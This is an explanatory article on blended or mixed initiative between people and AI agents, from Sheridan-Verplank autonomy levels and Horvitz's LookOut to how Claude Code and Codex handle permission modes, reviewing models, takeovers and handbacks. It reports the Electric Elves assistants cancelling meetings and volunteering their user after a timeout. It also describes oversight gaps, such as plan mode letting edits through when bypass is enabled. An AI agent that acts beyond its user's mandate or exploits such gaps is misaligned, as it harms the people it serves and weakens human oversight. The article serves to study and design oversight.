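# Blended initiative in human-agent control: passing work between people and AI agents

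## Human-led, agent-led and blended control

In blended initiative, a person and an AI agent divide the work between them. Either can start the next step, and control can pass back and forth before the work ends. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a file editor or a browser, to take actions toward a goal. Unlike a chatbot that only explains how to rename a hundred files, an agent renames them itself, so someone has to correct the files if it gets the names wrong.

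"Blended initiative" is an uncommon term. Most researchers write "mixed initiative", and those who work on robots also use "adjustable autonomy", "sliding autonomy" and "shared control", whose meanings overlap but differ slightly. The phrase "mixed initiative" goes back at least to 1970, when Jaime Carbonell used it for a tutoring program in which student and computer could ask each other questions. By the late 1990s it had become the name of a research area. Computer scientists were then debating whether software agents should take over whole tasks or people should keep control through graphical interfaces, and mixed initiative seemed to offer a way to resolve the dispute. Marti Hearst, introducing the 1999 essays of Allen, Horvitz and colleagues in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, defined it as a flexible strategy in which person and computer each contribute what they do best at the most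 suitable time. Hearst's example was AIDE, a program that helped a user explore a dataset by suggesting analyses and following the user's directions about what to try next. Horvitz also worked out a decision rule for when a program should act, ask or hold back. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction* (Jiang and Arkin, 2015) adapted such definitions to teams of people and robots.

### Initiative, authority and execution

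People who ask who is "in control" of a piece of work tend to conflate initiative, authority and execution. Initiative is proposing or starting the next step, authority is being able to permit or forbid it, and execution is carrying it out. If an agent proposes deleting an old database table, a developer agrees and the agent runs the command, the agent has the initiative and handles execution, while the developer has authority. If the developer asks for the deletion but a colleague who looks after the database has to agree first, the developer has the initiative but no authority over the deletion.

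Distinguishing initiative from authority explains some puzzling situations. A person who approves every action has full authority, but may never have had the initiative, having only chosen among steps the agent proposed. Another person types every request, but gave up authority over the details weeks ago by choosing a permission mode, the setting that determines which actions an agent may take without asking.

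People usually tell an agent what result they want but are vague about what it may do to achieve it. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research community on autonomous agents, gives the example of a personal assistant with access to its user's calendar and email. The user asks it to organise a busy week. That instruction doesn't distinguish between moving a routine appointment, which is probably fine, and cancelling an important meeting, which probably isn't. The assistant may overstep if it never checks with the user, but checking every change would stop it from being useful.

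### One task under three arrangements

Suppose card payments in a web shop sometimes fail for temporary reasons, such as a dropped connection to the card processor, and a developer asks an agent to make the shop retry them. The developer doesn't give a definition of done, meaning the conditions that must hold for the task to count as finished, so the agent has to infer one. It infers a common one in programming, which is that the shop's automated tests pass. The developer also needs the shop never to charge a customer twice for the same purchase, but didn't mention this in the request.

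Code can pass all of the shop's tests and still charge a customer twice. This can happen when the processor takes the money but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The shop's software treats the payment as failed and sends the charge again. Programmers usually prevent this by giving every attempt at one purchase the same identifier, so that the processor can recognise a repeat and return the first result without charging again. But the shop's tests use a stand-in for the processor that only accepts or declines cards. It never simulates a lost confirmation, so code without the identifier passes every test. The missing identifier is a silent defect, a fault in finished work that triggers no error and passes the available checks.

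In human-led work, the person decides each step and the agent suggests or carries it out. The developer asks where the shop's code sends charges, reads the answer, settles on at most three attempts, and then has to tell the agent which failures to retry. The problem lies in that last decision, which the developer has to make personally. A developer who stops to ask what a timeout means for the customer's money will probably find it. However, the developer has to attend to every step, including the dull ones.

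In agent-led work with approval, the agent plans and acts, and the person must permit some or all of its actions. Here the agent reads the code and proposes to wrap the charge in a retry loop, lengthen the wait after each failure, add tests and run the whole set. The developer accepts. This is plan approval, a decision on a whole proposed course of work before it starts. During the work, the developer also receives permission prompts, which are requests to allow one specific action, such as editing the payments file or running the tests. Each request is reasonable on its own, but none covers the lost confirmation, because nothing in the agent's definition of done depends on it. The developer can therefore have complete authority, approve every request, and still ship the defect.

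Under blended control, either side can start, pause, take over or return parts of the work while it is under way. The agent begins as before, but the developer sees timeouts on the list of failures to retry and pauses it. The developer writes the identifier by hand, adds a test in which the processor takes the money but the reply gets lost, and then gives the job back. Stepping in is called a takeover and giving the job back is called a handback. Both are transfers of control, the moments when responsibility for the next steps passes from one side to the other. The agent could also have started the transfer by stopping at the timeout and asking whether the customer might already have paid. Blended control adds chances to step in, but somebody still has to recognise them, and a developer who has never met a lost confirmation may miss the fault under any of these arrangements.

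Engineers who built remote manipulators in the 1970s distinguished between sharing and trading control. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and they trade control when one hands the task over completely and may later get it back. One undersea manipulator system of the period treated takeover as a separate state, because when the operator stepped in, the control arm in the operator's hand and the remote arm in the water could be in different positions. The positions had to match before work could continue. The developer faces a similar problem when taking over, because the files may have changed a good deal since the developer last looked.

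### The ten-level scale

The same line of engineering produced the best-known way of describing such arrangements. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and ranked the possible divisions of labour between operator and computer in ten levels. The version that later work usually reproduces runs roughly as follows.

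| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out that option if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts without asking, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
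| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Nearly half a century later, Mirsky and colleagues still cite a ten-level scale as the canonical example of its kind. It has lasted because it separates cases that the word "automatic" blurs, such as a system that acts only if the human approves (level 5) and one that acts unless the human vetoes it in time (level 6). Human-led work on the payment job falls in levels 1 to 4, or at level 5 when the agent carries out a step the developer has chosen. Agent-led work with approval is mostly at level 5.

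The rows mainly concern who picks an action and who carries it out, but much of the work comes before that choice. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so one system can be highly automated in some functions and mostly manual in others. For the payment job, a sensible setting might let the agent read the code and error logs freely and sort the failures into declined cards and dropped connections, let the developer choose which failures to retry, and have the agent write the code subject to approval. A single number such as "Level 5" would at best be an average of these four quite different settings.

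To choose the settings in their model, designers should first consider how a given level of automation affects the person's performance, then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. The person comes first because automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it, and can create new demands for coordination. For example, a developer who no longer writes the retry code has to read code they didn't write.

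### Why one ladder is not enough

Four levels describe control better than one, but still only at a single moment. In the blended version of the payment job, the agent drafted code under approval, then the developer worked alone, then the agent resumed. A ladder can show each of those positions but not the changes between them, which are what make the control blended.

A level also doesn't specify who may change it. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* uses the term invocation authority for the right to change how much of the work the machine does. A person or a computer can hold that right, or they can share it, each suggesting changes for the other to approve. The paper reports that earlier research had found that who holds the right affects task performance, workload and the operator's understanding of the situation, independently of which function the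 machine takes over. For example, two coding agents could both be at level 5, but one can stop and hand the work back on its own while the other continues until the developer interrupts.

Practitioners have run into the same difficulty with coding agents, where a popular scale runs from using no AI to building one's own system for directing many agents. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, objects that this scale confuses how far one agent may go unattended with how well a person can coordinate several, and puts the two on separate axes. Oddly, the essay then combines the axes into a single scale of six levels, from an agent that only makes suggestions to a managing agent that assigns work and calls on people when something goes wrong. Osmani also concedes that engineers normally move between levels a few times within one task. This is one practitioner's experience and not a measurement,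 but it fits the older objection that the levels are useful for labelling a stretch of work but describe a whole job poorly.

### What meaningful oversight requires

None of this settles whether the person in the arrangement can do any good. Oversight is meaningful when a person has the information, time, competence and power to notice a problem and change the outcome. The European Union's AI Act contains a legal version of much of this. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the text of the provision as amended to July 2026, requires providers to build certain AI systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

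- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

On the payment job, the developer can undo a code change in seconds, but a customer who has paid twice needs a refund and may already have gone overdrawn. To judge whether an agent can safely run with little supervision, Osmani asks how soon anyone would know that it had gone wrong, how cleanly they could undo the result, and what evidence would show that it was right.

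The AI Act's duty to support awareness of automation bias is limited, because people can be aware of a bias and still have it. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between the companies that provide a system, which must enable this awareness, and the organisations that deploy it. Article 14 also doesn't explicitly mention time, and it specifies competence, training and authority only for the two people who must separately confirm a match made by a remote biometric identification system.

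Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and it does not apply yet. The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. According to DLA Piper, another law firm, they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and migration, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that is, or is part of, a product already covered by EU safety legislation. An agent that edits a web shop's payment code would ordinarily fall outside both groups, but the same agent might be covered if it were set to rank job applicants. Article 14 can therefore serve as a standard for judging most of the coding agents now in use, but it is not a legal requirement for them.

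Even as a yardstick, it doesn't specify what the screen should show. Mirsky and colleagues observe that repeated requests for approval can wear people down, and that passing a decision up to a person achieves little if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. On the payment job, the context the developer needs includes the agent's inferred definition of done. If the screen shows "all tests pass", the developer can reply that nobody may pay twice. The trace, the record of plans, actions and results that an agent shows its user, should also list the files the agent touched and the commands it ran, so that the developer can tell whether the tests covered a lost confirmation. If the agent had no way to know whether a timed-out payment had gone through, the developer needs to know that before approving the code that retries it.

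## How current agents share control with users

The coding agents on sale in late 2026 let a user switch between human-led work, agent-led work with approval and blended control during a job. The makers' manuals and release notes are the best source on how this works. They show which controls exist, such as a key that stops the agent, but not whether people press it or read a plan before approving it. A documented control can also malfunction. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault in its coding agent, Codex, that let a delayed stop interrupt later work, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements.

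### Claude Code's permission modes

Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, edits the files in a project folder and runs shell commands. Users decide how closely to supervise it mainly by choosing a permission mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists what the agent may do without asking in each mode. There are five main modes.

| Mode | What the agent does without asking the user |
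|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files |
| Accept edits | Reads and edits files, and runs common file commands |
| Plan | Reads files and explores, but leaves the source code alone |
| Auto | Nearly everything, subject to automatic safety checks |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no checks |

In manual mode, the developer on the payment job gets a prompt before the agent edits the payments file and another before it runs the tests. Accept-edits mode removes the first prompt but keeps the second, and it also lets the agent move, copy and delete files inside the project folder without a prompt. Anthropic suggests this mode for people who prefer to review changes afterwards rather than approve each one. Bypass-permissions mode removes both prompts, and Anthropic recommends it only on isolated machines, where the agent cannot damage the user's own system. Even in this mode, a command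 that would wipe the user's home folder still brings up a prompt, unless the user has turned that prompt off too.

In plan mode, the agent studies the code, proposes a plan and waits for the user to choose one of three answers. "Yes, and use auto mode" accepts the plan and lets the agent carry it out under automatic checks. "Yes, manually approve edits" accepts the plan, but the user then reviews each edit. "No, keep planning" sends the agent back to planning with the user's comments. Both yes answers settle the plan's content and the level of supervision together, and a developer who is thinking hard about the plan may not give much thought to the supervision.

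The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it before the agent proceeds. On the payment job, this is the easiest time to catch the double charge, because no code exists yet. The user could add one line saying that no customer may pay twice, and the agent would then have to meet that condition before treating the job as done.

Plan mode normally blocks edits until the user approves. But if the user started a terminal session with the bypass option available, any edit the agent attempts while planning will go through, even though its instructions still say not to edit. xAI's coding agent, by contrast, limits its editing tools during planning and keeps the plan review, even when the user has set it to approve everything.

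Users can press Shift+Tab at any point in a session to cycle through the modes. A prompt about a shell command may also offer an option that approves the command and switches the whole session to auto mode. Asking the agent in conversation to change its mode has no effect. Invocation authority, the right to change the level of automation, belongs almost entirely to the user. The main exception is auto mode, which can suspend itself.

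### Auto mode and its reviewing model

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment in which automatic checks caught far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did, and with records showing that users approve almost every prompt. The company has since extended the default to all plans for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, but users can choose another mode and organisations can turn auto mode off. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

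In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model, called the reviewing model, allows or blocks some of the agent's proposed actions in place of the user. Claude Code first applies any rules that the user or the organisation has written, such as "always ask before this command". It then allows most reading, and most edits inside the project folder, without review. The remaining actions, mainly shell commands and network access, go to the reviewing model. By default, that model blocks deployments to live systems, mass deletion of cloud storage, the merging of code changes that no human has approved, and many other risky actions.

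This order matters for the payment job. The faulty retry loop is an edit inside the project folder, so neither the developer nor the reviewing model checks it before the agent writes it. The model does check the command that runs the tests, but it checks for actions that go beyond the request or could do damage, and running tests does neither. It would probably stop the agent from deploying the shop, whether or not its code was faulty. But it allows the agent to push code (upload it to the team's shared repository), even to the main branch. If a company's live site updates automatically from that branch, the push could deploy the code. A developer there can write a rule that forces a prompt before every push.

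Users can also set limits in ordinary conversation. If the developer writes "don't push", the reviewing model blocks pushes until a later message from the developer lifts the limit. The agent cannot lift it by deciding on its own that a condition has been met. However, the model looks for the limit in the conversation at each check, so the limit can be lost if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops the message that contained it. A written rule avoids this. Permission given in conversation is narrower than a limit. It has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and it normally covers that action only once.

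When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another approach. The user can also approve a retry from a list of recent blocks. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Users cannot change these thresholds. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action Claude Code asks about, so the return to manual approval can be very short. In an unattended run, the agent skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of the work.

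Only blocked actions count towards this fallback, and an agent that has misunderstood what a timeout means for a customer's money may never have an action blocked. Auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt explicitly relies on them, so the agent is less likely to ask about timeouts in the payment job. A developer who wants it to ask should say so at the start, for example by telling it to check before deciding which failures to retry.

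A feature called "You should know", off by default, partly addresses the same problem. Anthropic describes it as a side agent that rereads the conversation during longer tasks and looks for one thing the user may have missed, such as a trade-off that the main agent made without mentioning it. The side agent cannot read files or run commands. Its note goes only to the user, who decides whether to pass it on to the main agent. The developer needs a note about retrying timeouts, but the feature might not produce one.

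### Codex: what it can reach, when it asks and who answers

OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes the sandbox, the approval policy and the reviewer as three separate settings in Codex. Claude Code's modes partly combine them.

Codex's sandbox limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. In the usual setting for local work, Codex can edit files and run routine commands in the project folder, but it has no network access by default. A stricter setting only lets it read files, and a looser one removes the sandbox.

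The approval policy determines when Codex must ask the user for approval. Under `on-request`, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it. Under `never`, it doesn't ask, though any sandbox still applies. Codex used to have a stricter policy, `untrusted`, which required approval for any command outside a known-safe set, even if the sandbox would have contained it. OpenAI removed this policy in August 2026, according to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), an independent guide to the change. Teams that relied on it can instead write rules that force a prompt before particular commands.

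The reviewer, either the user or a reviewing model, answers the agent's requests for approval. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, recommends starting most tasks with the user as reviewer, and notes that changing the reviewer does not widen the sandbox. A user who is the reviewer can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. By approving it for the session, the user gives up authority over later actions they have not yet seen.

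With the default settings, Codex can write the whole retry loop and run the shop's tests without prompting the developer. It prompts only if it needs something outside the sandbox, such as a connection to the card processor's test server, and that prompt concerns network access rather than the timeouts. A developer who wants to approve every edit can choose the read-only sandbox, where Codex has to ask before it changes a file, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains. Claude Code also has an optional sandbox for shell commands, so the two products differ less in which controls they offer than in which one each mainly relies on.

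OpenAI added the reviewing model in April 2026. Before that, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), users had to choose between a default mode that often asked for approval and a full-access mode that removed both the interruptions and the oversight. The reviewing model handles only requests that would otherwise have gone to a person. It receives a condensed record of the conversation and the exact action proposed, and it returns a decision with a reason. If it refuses, Codex must find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user.

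Codex's fallback is blunter than Claude Code's. After three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews, it ends the current turn, meaning the work that follows a user's message. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a user can respond to a refusal by picking the action from a list and approving one retry. The retry goes back to the reviewing model, which can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. Claude Code also has some blocks that no message in the conversation can clear. The user still has final authority over the blocked actions, but has to leave auto mode and answer an ordinary prompt to use it.

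### Stopping an agent and taking over from it

A user can correct an agent without stopping it. If the user types a message while Claude Code is running commands, the agent receives it after those commands finish, within the same turn. A separate shortcut sends the message immediately and moves any running shell command to the background, where it continues while the agent reads the message. Pressing Escape stops the current response or command but keeps the work done so far, according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*.

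In Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, users can press Escape at a permission prompt to refuse that one request, and the agent continues without the requested tool. Pressing Ctrl+C halts the operation. Neither key reverses changes the agent has already made, but a separate command returns the project to an earlier point in the session. Claude Code has a similar command.

Rolling back a project cannot recall an email or refund a payment. Stopping an agent while it is waiting for another company's server can also recreate the web shop's original problem: the server may have carried out the request, but the stopped agent won't receive the confirmation. Someone then has to check whether the request went through before anyone tries again.

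Once an agent has stopped, nobody is doing the task. A person who takes over needs to know which files the agent has changed and which of its commands are still running. When the person hands the task back, the agent needs the same kind of information about the person's work. Operators of the undersea manipulator had the same problem with its two arms.

Claude Code partly solves the problem of keeping the agent informed when a user takes over. If the user types an exclamation mark before a shell command, Claude Code runs it without involving the agent, then adds the command and its output to the conversation for the agent to read. By default, the agent also responds to the output, so a developer who runs the tests halfway through a takeover may restart the agent too early. A setting turns these responses off.

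Closing the program does not reliably stop an agent either. On 31 October 2026, the Codex desktop app began asking users who reopened it after a quit or crash whether to resume interrupted chats or keep them paused. According to Releasebot, the app began automatically resuming eligible chats from the previous 24 hours on 10 November, which shifted the initiative for restarting work from the user to the software.

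Taking over a live browser is harder in one respect, because a half-completed form or a logged-in account has no list of changed lines to consult. Much of the control that browser agents give users is approval of the agent's actions. The browser extension Claude in Chrome, for example, has manual, automatic and skip-all modes much like those of Claude Code. Microsoft's research prototype Magentic-UI lets the person take over by clicking and typing in the page the agent was using. When the person hands control back, the agent has to re-examine the page, since the person may have logged in, changed a date or emptied the basket.

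### Approving a result

Some products wait until an agent has prepared a result and then ask the user to authorise it. Before ChatGPT's agent pays through the wallet that OpenAI launched in November 2026, the user checks the seller, items, total and card, then confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. This lets the user approve the payment without taking over the checkout. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, adds that the wallet hides the real card number from the agent.

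The nearest equivalent in programming is the review of a finished set of changes. Claude Code has a viewer that shows all the changes the user has not yet saved to the project's history, and also the changes from each turn separately. OpenAI advises Codex users to treat the agent's code like any colleague's, by reading the changed lines and running checks aimed at them. Reviewing code is harder than reviewing a purchase. A shopper can compare a total with a price seen a minute earlier, using only what is on the screen. Someone reviewing a retry loop has to remember that a confirmation can get lost, because the code doesn't show it.

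### The payment job in one session

Suppose the developer opens Claude Code in plan mode and asks for the retries. The agent again proposes a retry loop with tests. Control then passes between the developer and the agent three times before the work is ready for review.

The first transfer comes when the developer answers "Yes, and use auto mode". The agent edits the payments file without asking for permission and starts the tests with the reviewing model's approval. While the tests run, the developer looks through the edits and notices that the code retries timeouts.

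The developer presses Escape, which stops the tests and leaves the edits in place. If the developer had sent an urgent message instead, the tests could have kept running in the background while the files changed, and the result might not have been valid for either version of the code. The second transfer happens when the developer starts working on the payments file directly. The developer adds the missing identifier and a test for the lost confirmation. The developer has switched off the agent's automatic responses and now runs the tests with an exclamation-mark command. They pass, and the result is in the conversation for the agent to use later.

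To hand the work back, the developer uses another such command to print the changed lines into the conversation. The developer then tells the agent to keep the identifier on every attempt, never charge a customer twice, finish the error messages, and not push until the developer has reviewed the changes. This third transfer gives the agent the condition it failed to infer at the start, and gives the reviewing model a reason to block a push it would otherwise have allowed.

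When the agent reports that it has finished, the developer opens the viewer and reads the changes from the last turn. The agent has moved the retry loop into a new function. The developer checks that the code creates the identifier before the loop begins. If the code created it inside the loop, each attempt would have a new identifier, and the processor would again take the money twice.

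## Theory: when control should change hands

In the Claude Code session, the developer started every transfer of control. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to work out when an agent should start a transfer itself by stopping to ask, when it should act without asking, and when it should do nothing. Much of this work builds on one short calculation.

### LookOut and the threshold for acting

The calculation dates from 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied it to LookOut, a calendar assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something or look at the calendar. It could then open the calendar and fill in a draft appointment, ask whether the user wanted that, or wait for the user to click its icon.

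The estimate came from a program that classified text. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Turning the estimate into a choice takes a utility, a number for how good or bad an outcome is, for each of four cases: the assistant acts or holds back, and the user did or did not want the action. The expected utility of acting is the average of the two cases in which the assistant acts, weighted by the probability p that the user wants the action:

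expected utility of acting = p × (utility of a wanted action) + (1 − p) × (utility of an unwanted action)

Holding back has a formula of the same form. Each option is a straight line when plotted against p, and the two lines cross at a threshold. The assistant should act above that threshold and hold back below it. Asking the user adds a third line. Asking is usually better than acting when the user doesn't want the action, and worse when the user does, because the question wastes a little time. There are then two thresholds. Asking becomes better than holding back at the lower one, and acting becomes better than asking at the higher one.

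Both thresholds change with the circumstances. If the user is absorbed in another task, an unwanted calendar window does more harm, so LookOut should require a higher probability that the user wants one before opening it. If the user is in a hurry, missing a chance to help does more harm, so the threshold falls. Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. People spent longer on long messages before they wanted the calendar, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with them. If the user ignored a question, LookOut waited for a time that depended on its estimate of how likely the user was to want help, then apologised and withdrew the question.

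LookOut's mistakes did little harm, since a user could close an unwanted calendar in a second. The paper includes timing data from several users but no comparison of people working with and without the rule, so its only support for the rule is its argument.

### A database change, worked through

Suppose the agent on the payment job wants to store the identifier for each purchase, and the shop's live database has no column for it. The agent could add one now. The developer may want that, or may prefer to wait until the shop is quiet, because the change could lock the payments table and hold up customers. Let p be the probability that the developer wants the change made now. The following utilities are illustrative, not measured:

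- a wanted change is worth 10;
- an unwanted change costs 30;
- leaving the database alone is worth 0;
- asking costs 2, whatever the answer.

If the agent cannot ask, the expected utility of acting is 10p − 30(1 − p), or 40p − 30. This is above zero when p exceeds 0.75, so the agent should act only if it is more than 75% sure.

Now suppose the agent can ask a developer who never errs. A wanted change goes ahead and is worth 10 − 2 = 8. The developer stops an unwanted one, which leaves only the −2 for asking. The expected utility of asking is therefore 8p − 2(1 − p), or 10p − 2. Asking beats doing nothing when p exceeds 0.20. It beats acting when 10p − 2 > 40p − 30, or when p is below 28/30 (about 0.93). The agent should therefore do nothing below 0.20, ask between 0.20 and 0.93, and act above 0.93. At p = 0.80, for example, acting is worth 2 and asking is worth 6.

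The upper threshold depends heavily on how much damage an unwanted change does. If that damage were 300 instead of 30, the agent would have to be more than 99.3% sure before acting without asking.

Real reviewers miss things, as later experiments with people measure. Suppose the developer approves every wanted change but stops only a share d of the unwanted ones. An unwanted change that the developer approves is worth −32, the damage plus the cost of the question. The expected utility of asking becomes:

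8p + (1 − p) × [−2d − 32(1 − d)] = 8p − (1 − p)(32 − 30d)

Asking now beats doing nothing when p is above (32 − 30d)/(40 − 30d), and beats acting when p is below 1 − 1/(15d). The range of p in which asking is best shrinks as the reviewer gets worse, that is, as d falls.

| Share of unwanted changes the reviewer stops (d) | Asking is the best choice when p is between |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.20 and 0.93 |
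| 0.80 | 0.50 and 0.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.68 and 0.87 |
| 0.30 | 0.74 and 0.78 |
| 0.25 | never |

The range shrinks to a single point at p = 0.75, where acting and doing nothing are both worth 0. Asking is worth 7.5d − 2 there, which is positive only if d exceeds 4/15, or about 0.27. If the reviewer's d is lower, asking is never the best choice.

The range in which the agent should ask shrinks mostly at the lower end. If the agent estimates a 30% chance that a change is wanted, it is worth having a careful developer review it. If the developer stops only half of the unwanted changes, the agent should drop that change without asking. An agent's most doubtful proposals most need a good reviewer, so a prompt is not always the safe option that designers often take it to be.

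This calculation treats d as a fixed property of the developer, but *The Oversight Game* (2025) makes checking a choice. The agent chooses whether to go ahead or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it, each without first seeing the other's choice. A check takes place only if the agent asks and the human has chosen to oversee. If the agent asks and the human trusts it, the proposed action goes ahead unchanged and unchecked, as when d = 0, and the agent still incurs the penalty for asking. A later version, *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), gives each side private information and sets separate penalties for asking and checking, so a human may have good reason to approve a request without checking it. In both models the human cannot override an action that the agent takes without asking, whereas a user watching a commercial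 coding agent can press Escape to interrupt it.

### When nobody answers

The calculation also assumes that a person will answer the agent's question. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) dropped that assumption in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, after their own system had failed when people didn't answer. Their research group at the University of Southern California used Electric Elves, which gave each person a software assistant called Friday that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and found presenters for research talks.

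The first version of Friday learned from its user's past answers what to do and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, even while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself, and the failures became more dramatic. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director and, on another occasion, volunteered Tambe for an unwanted presentation. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out. Another Friday delayed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was correctly applying a learned rule, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else.

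A transfer-of-control strategy replaces the single decision to ask or act with an ordered plan that sets who decides, how long to wait for them and what to do next. For example, H(5)A means "give the human five minutes, then let the agent decide". A plan can also include a step, D, that allows more time for a decision, such as moving a meeting back by 15 minutes. HDA means asking the human, delaying the meeting if no answer comes, and letting the agent decide if there is still no answer.

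To compare plans, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected utility of each:

expected utility = ∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt, for t from 0 to infinity

P(t) is the probability density of a decision arriving at time t, Q(t) is the expected quality of a decision by whoever has control then, and W(t) is what the team has lost by waiting until then. The integral adds up the value of a decision at every possible moment, weighted by how likely it is to come at that moment. For a plan that gives the human until time T and then lets the agent decide at once, the formula splits in two:

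∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Qₕ(t) − W(t)] dt + (probability of no answer by T) × [Qₐ(T) − W(T)]

Here Qₕ is the quality of the human's decision and Qₐ is the quality of the agent's. Postponing a meeting, say to 3:15, slows the build-up of harm from waiting, because people don't mind waiting as much before the new start time. But the change also causes the team a fixed amount of disruption.

The second half of the formula explains the cancelled research meeting, as the database change shows. Suppose p is 0.60, the delay itself has no cost, and there is an even chance that the developer, who never errs, will answer in time. The developer's decision is worth 6 on average, because 60% of the time it leads to a change worth 10. If the agent leaves the database alone when no answer comes, the plan is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 = 1. If the agent makes the change when no answer comes, the second term becomes 0.5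 × (−6), and the plan is worth −2. Both plans involve the same question and wait, but the second is worse than leaving the database alone without asking. The second plan is level 6 on the ten-level scale, at which the agent acts unless vetoed.

No such plan is best in every situation, but Scerri and colleagues prove some general results. An agent that has handed over a decision should eventually take it back if, at some point, the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the human's judgement over its own. If the harm from waiting doesn't accelerate and the chance of an answer stays constant, the agent should wait until the human answers. Acting to gain more time is worthwhile only when it prevents more harm than it causes. In their example, it helps most when the chance of an answer is moderate, because an unlikely answer probably won't come anyway and a likely one doesn't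 need the extra time.

The researchers estimated that users answered in about five minutes at their desks and in about an hour on a handheld device. For a small meeting with the user in the office, having the agent Friday decide immediately scored 14.8 in the model, while waiting indefinitely scored −277. Asking the user first and then deciding scored 41.9, and adding a delay in between raised the score only slightly, to 42.05. When the user was away from the department and had only a passive role in a large meeting, asking first scored no better than having Friday decide immediately.

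In the rebuilt system, each Friday planned with a Markov decision process, a method for planning a series of steps whose results are uncertain, and replanned as its user moved around. Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Users delayed many meetings themselves, but for most of them, Friday made at least half of the delays on its own. None of the earlier disasters recurred. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the users belonged to a research group that included the system's builders, and there was no comparison group. Some users also began arriving a minute or two early, in case Friday decided they were late and moved the meeting.

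A coding agent can put off a decision about the live database by writing the error messages or trying the change on a copy while it waits for an answer. Mirsky and colleagues suggest using transfer-of-control strategies for today's agents, but point out that the models would have to allow for permissions, tools with uncertain results, and actions that may be impossible to reverse, complications that were mostly absent when moving a meeting.

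### Why steering can be averaged and code cannot

So far, one side or the other makes each decision. In robotics, both can control the same movement at the same instant. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, use a standard formula for this when people correct a robot arm:

command sent to the robot = (1 − a) × human's command + a × machine's command

When a is 0 the person has full control, and when a is 1 the machine does. Suppose the person pushes the arm sideways at 10 centimetres a second and the machine's command is 4 centimetres a second in the same direction. If a is 0.5, the arm moves at 7 centimetres a second.

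The value of a can change from moment to moment. Smith and colleagues lower it when the two commands point in different directions, when the machine is in a situation unlike its training data, or when the person pushes hard. They calculate it separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, because people seldom steer all of these at once. They also smooth the changes so the person has time to react as control shifts.

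This works because the commands are quantities on a nearly linear scale, so a point between two reasonable movements is usually reasonable too. But even in steering, if a person swerves left around a post and the machine swerves right, the average goes straight into the post. Lowering a when the commands disagree partly protects against this by giving the person more control.

File edits and shell commands have no such scale. Nothing lies halfway between retrying timeouts and not retrying them, or between deleting a table and keeping it. A few settings are numbers, but averaging them can still fail. If the developer wants one attempt because the processor forbids retries, and the agent proposes five, the average of three breaks the processor's rule. So blended control in software can't mean mixing two commands into one.

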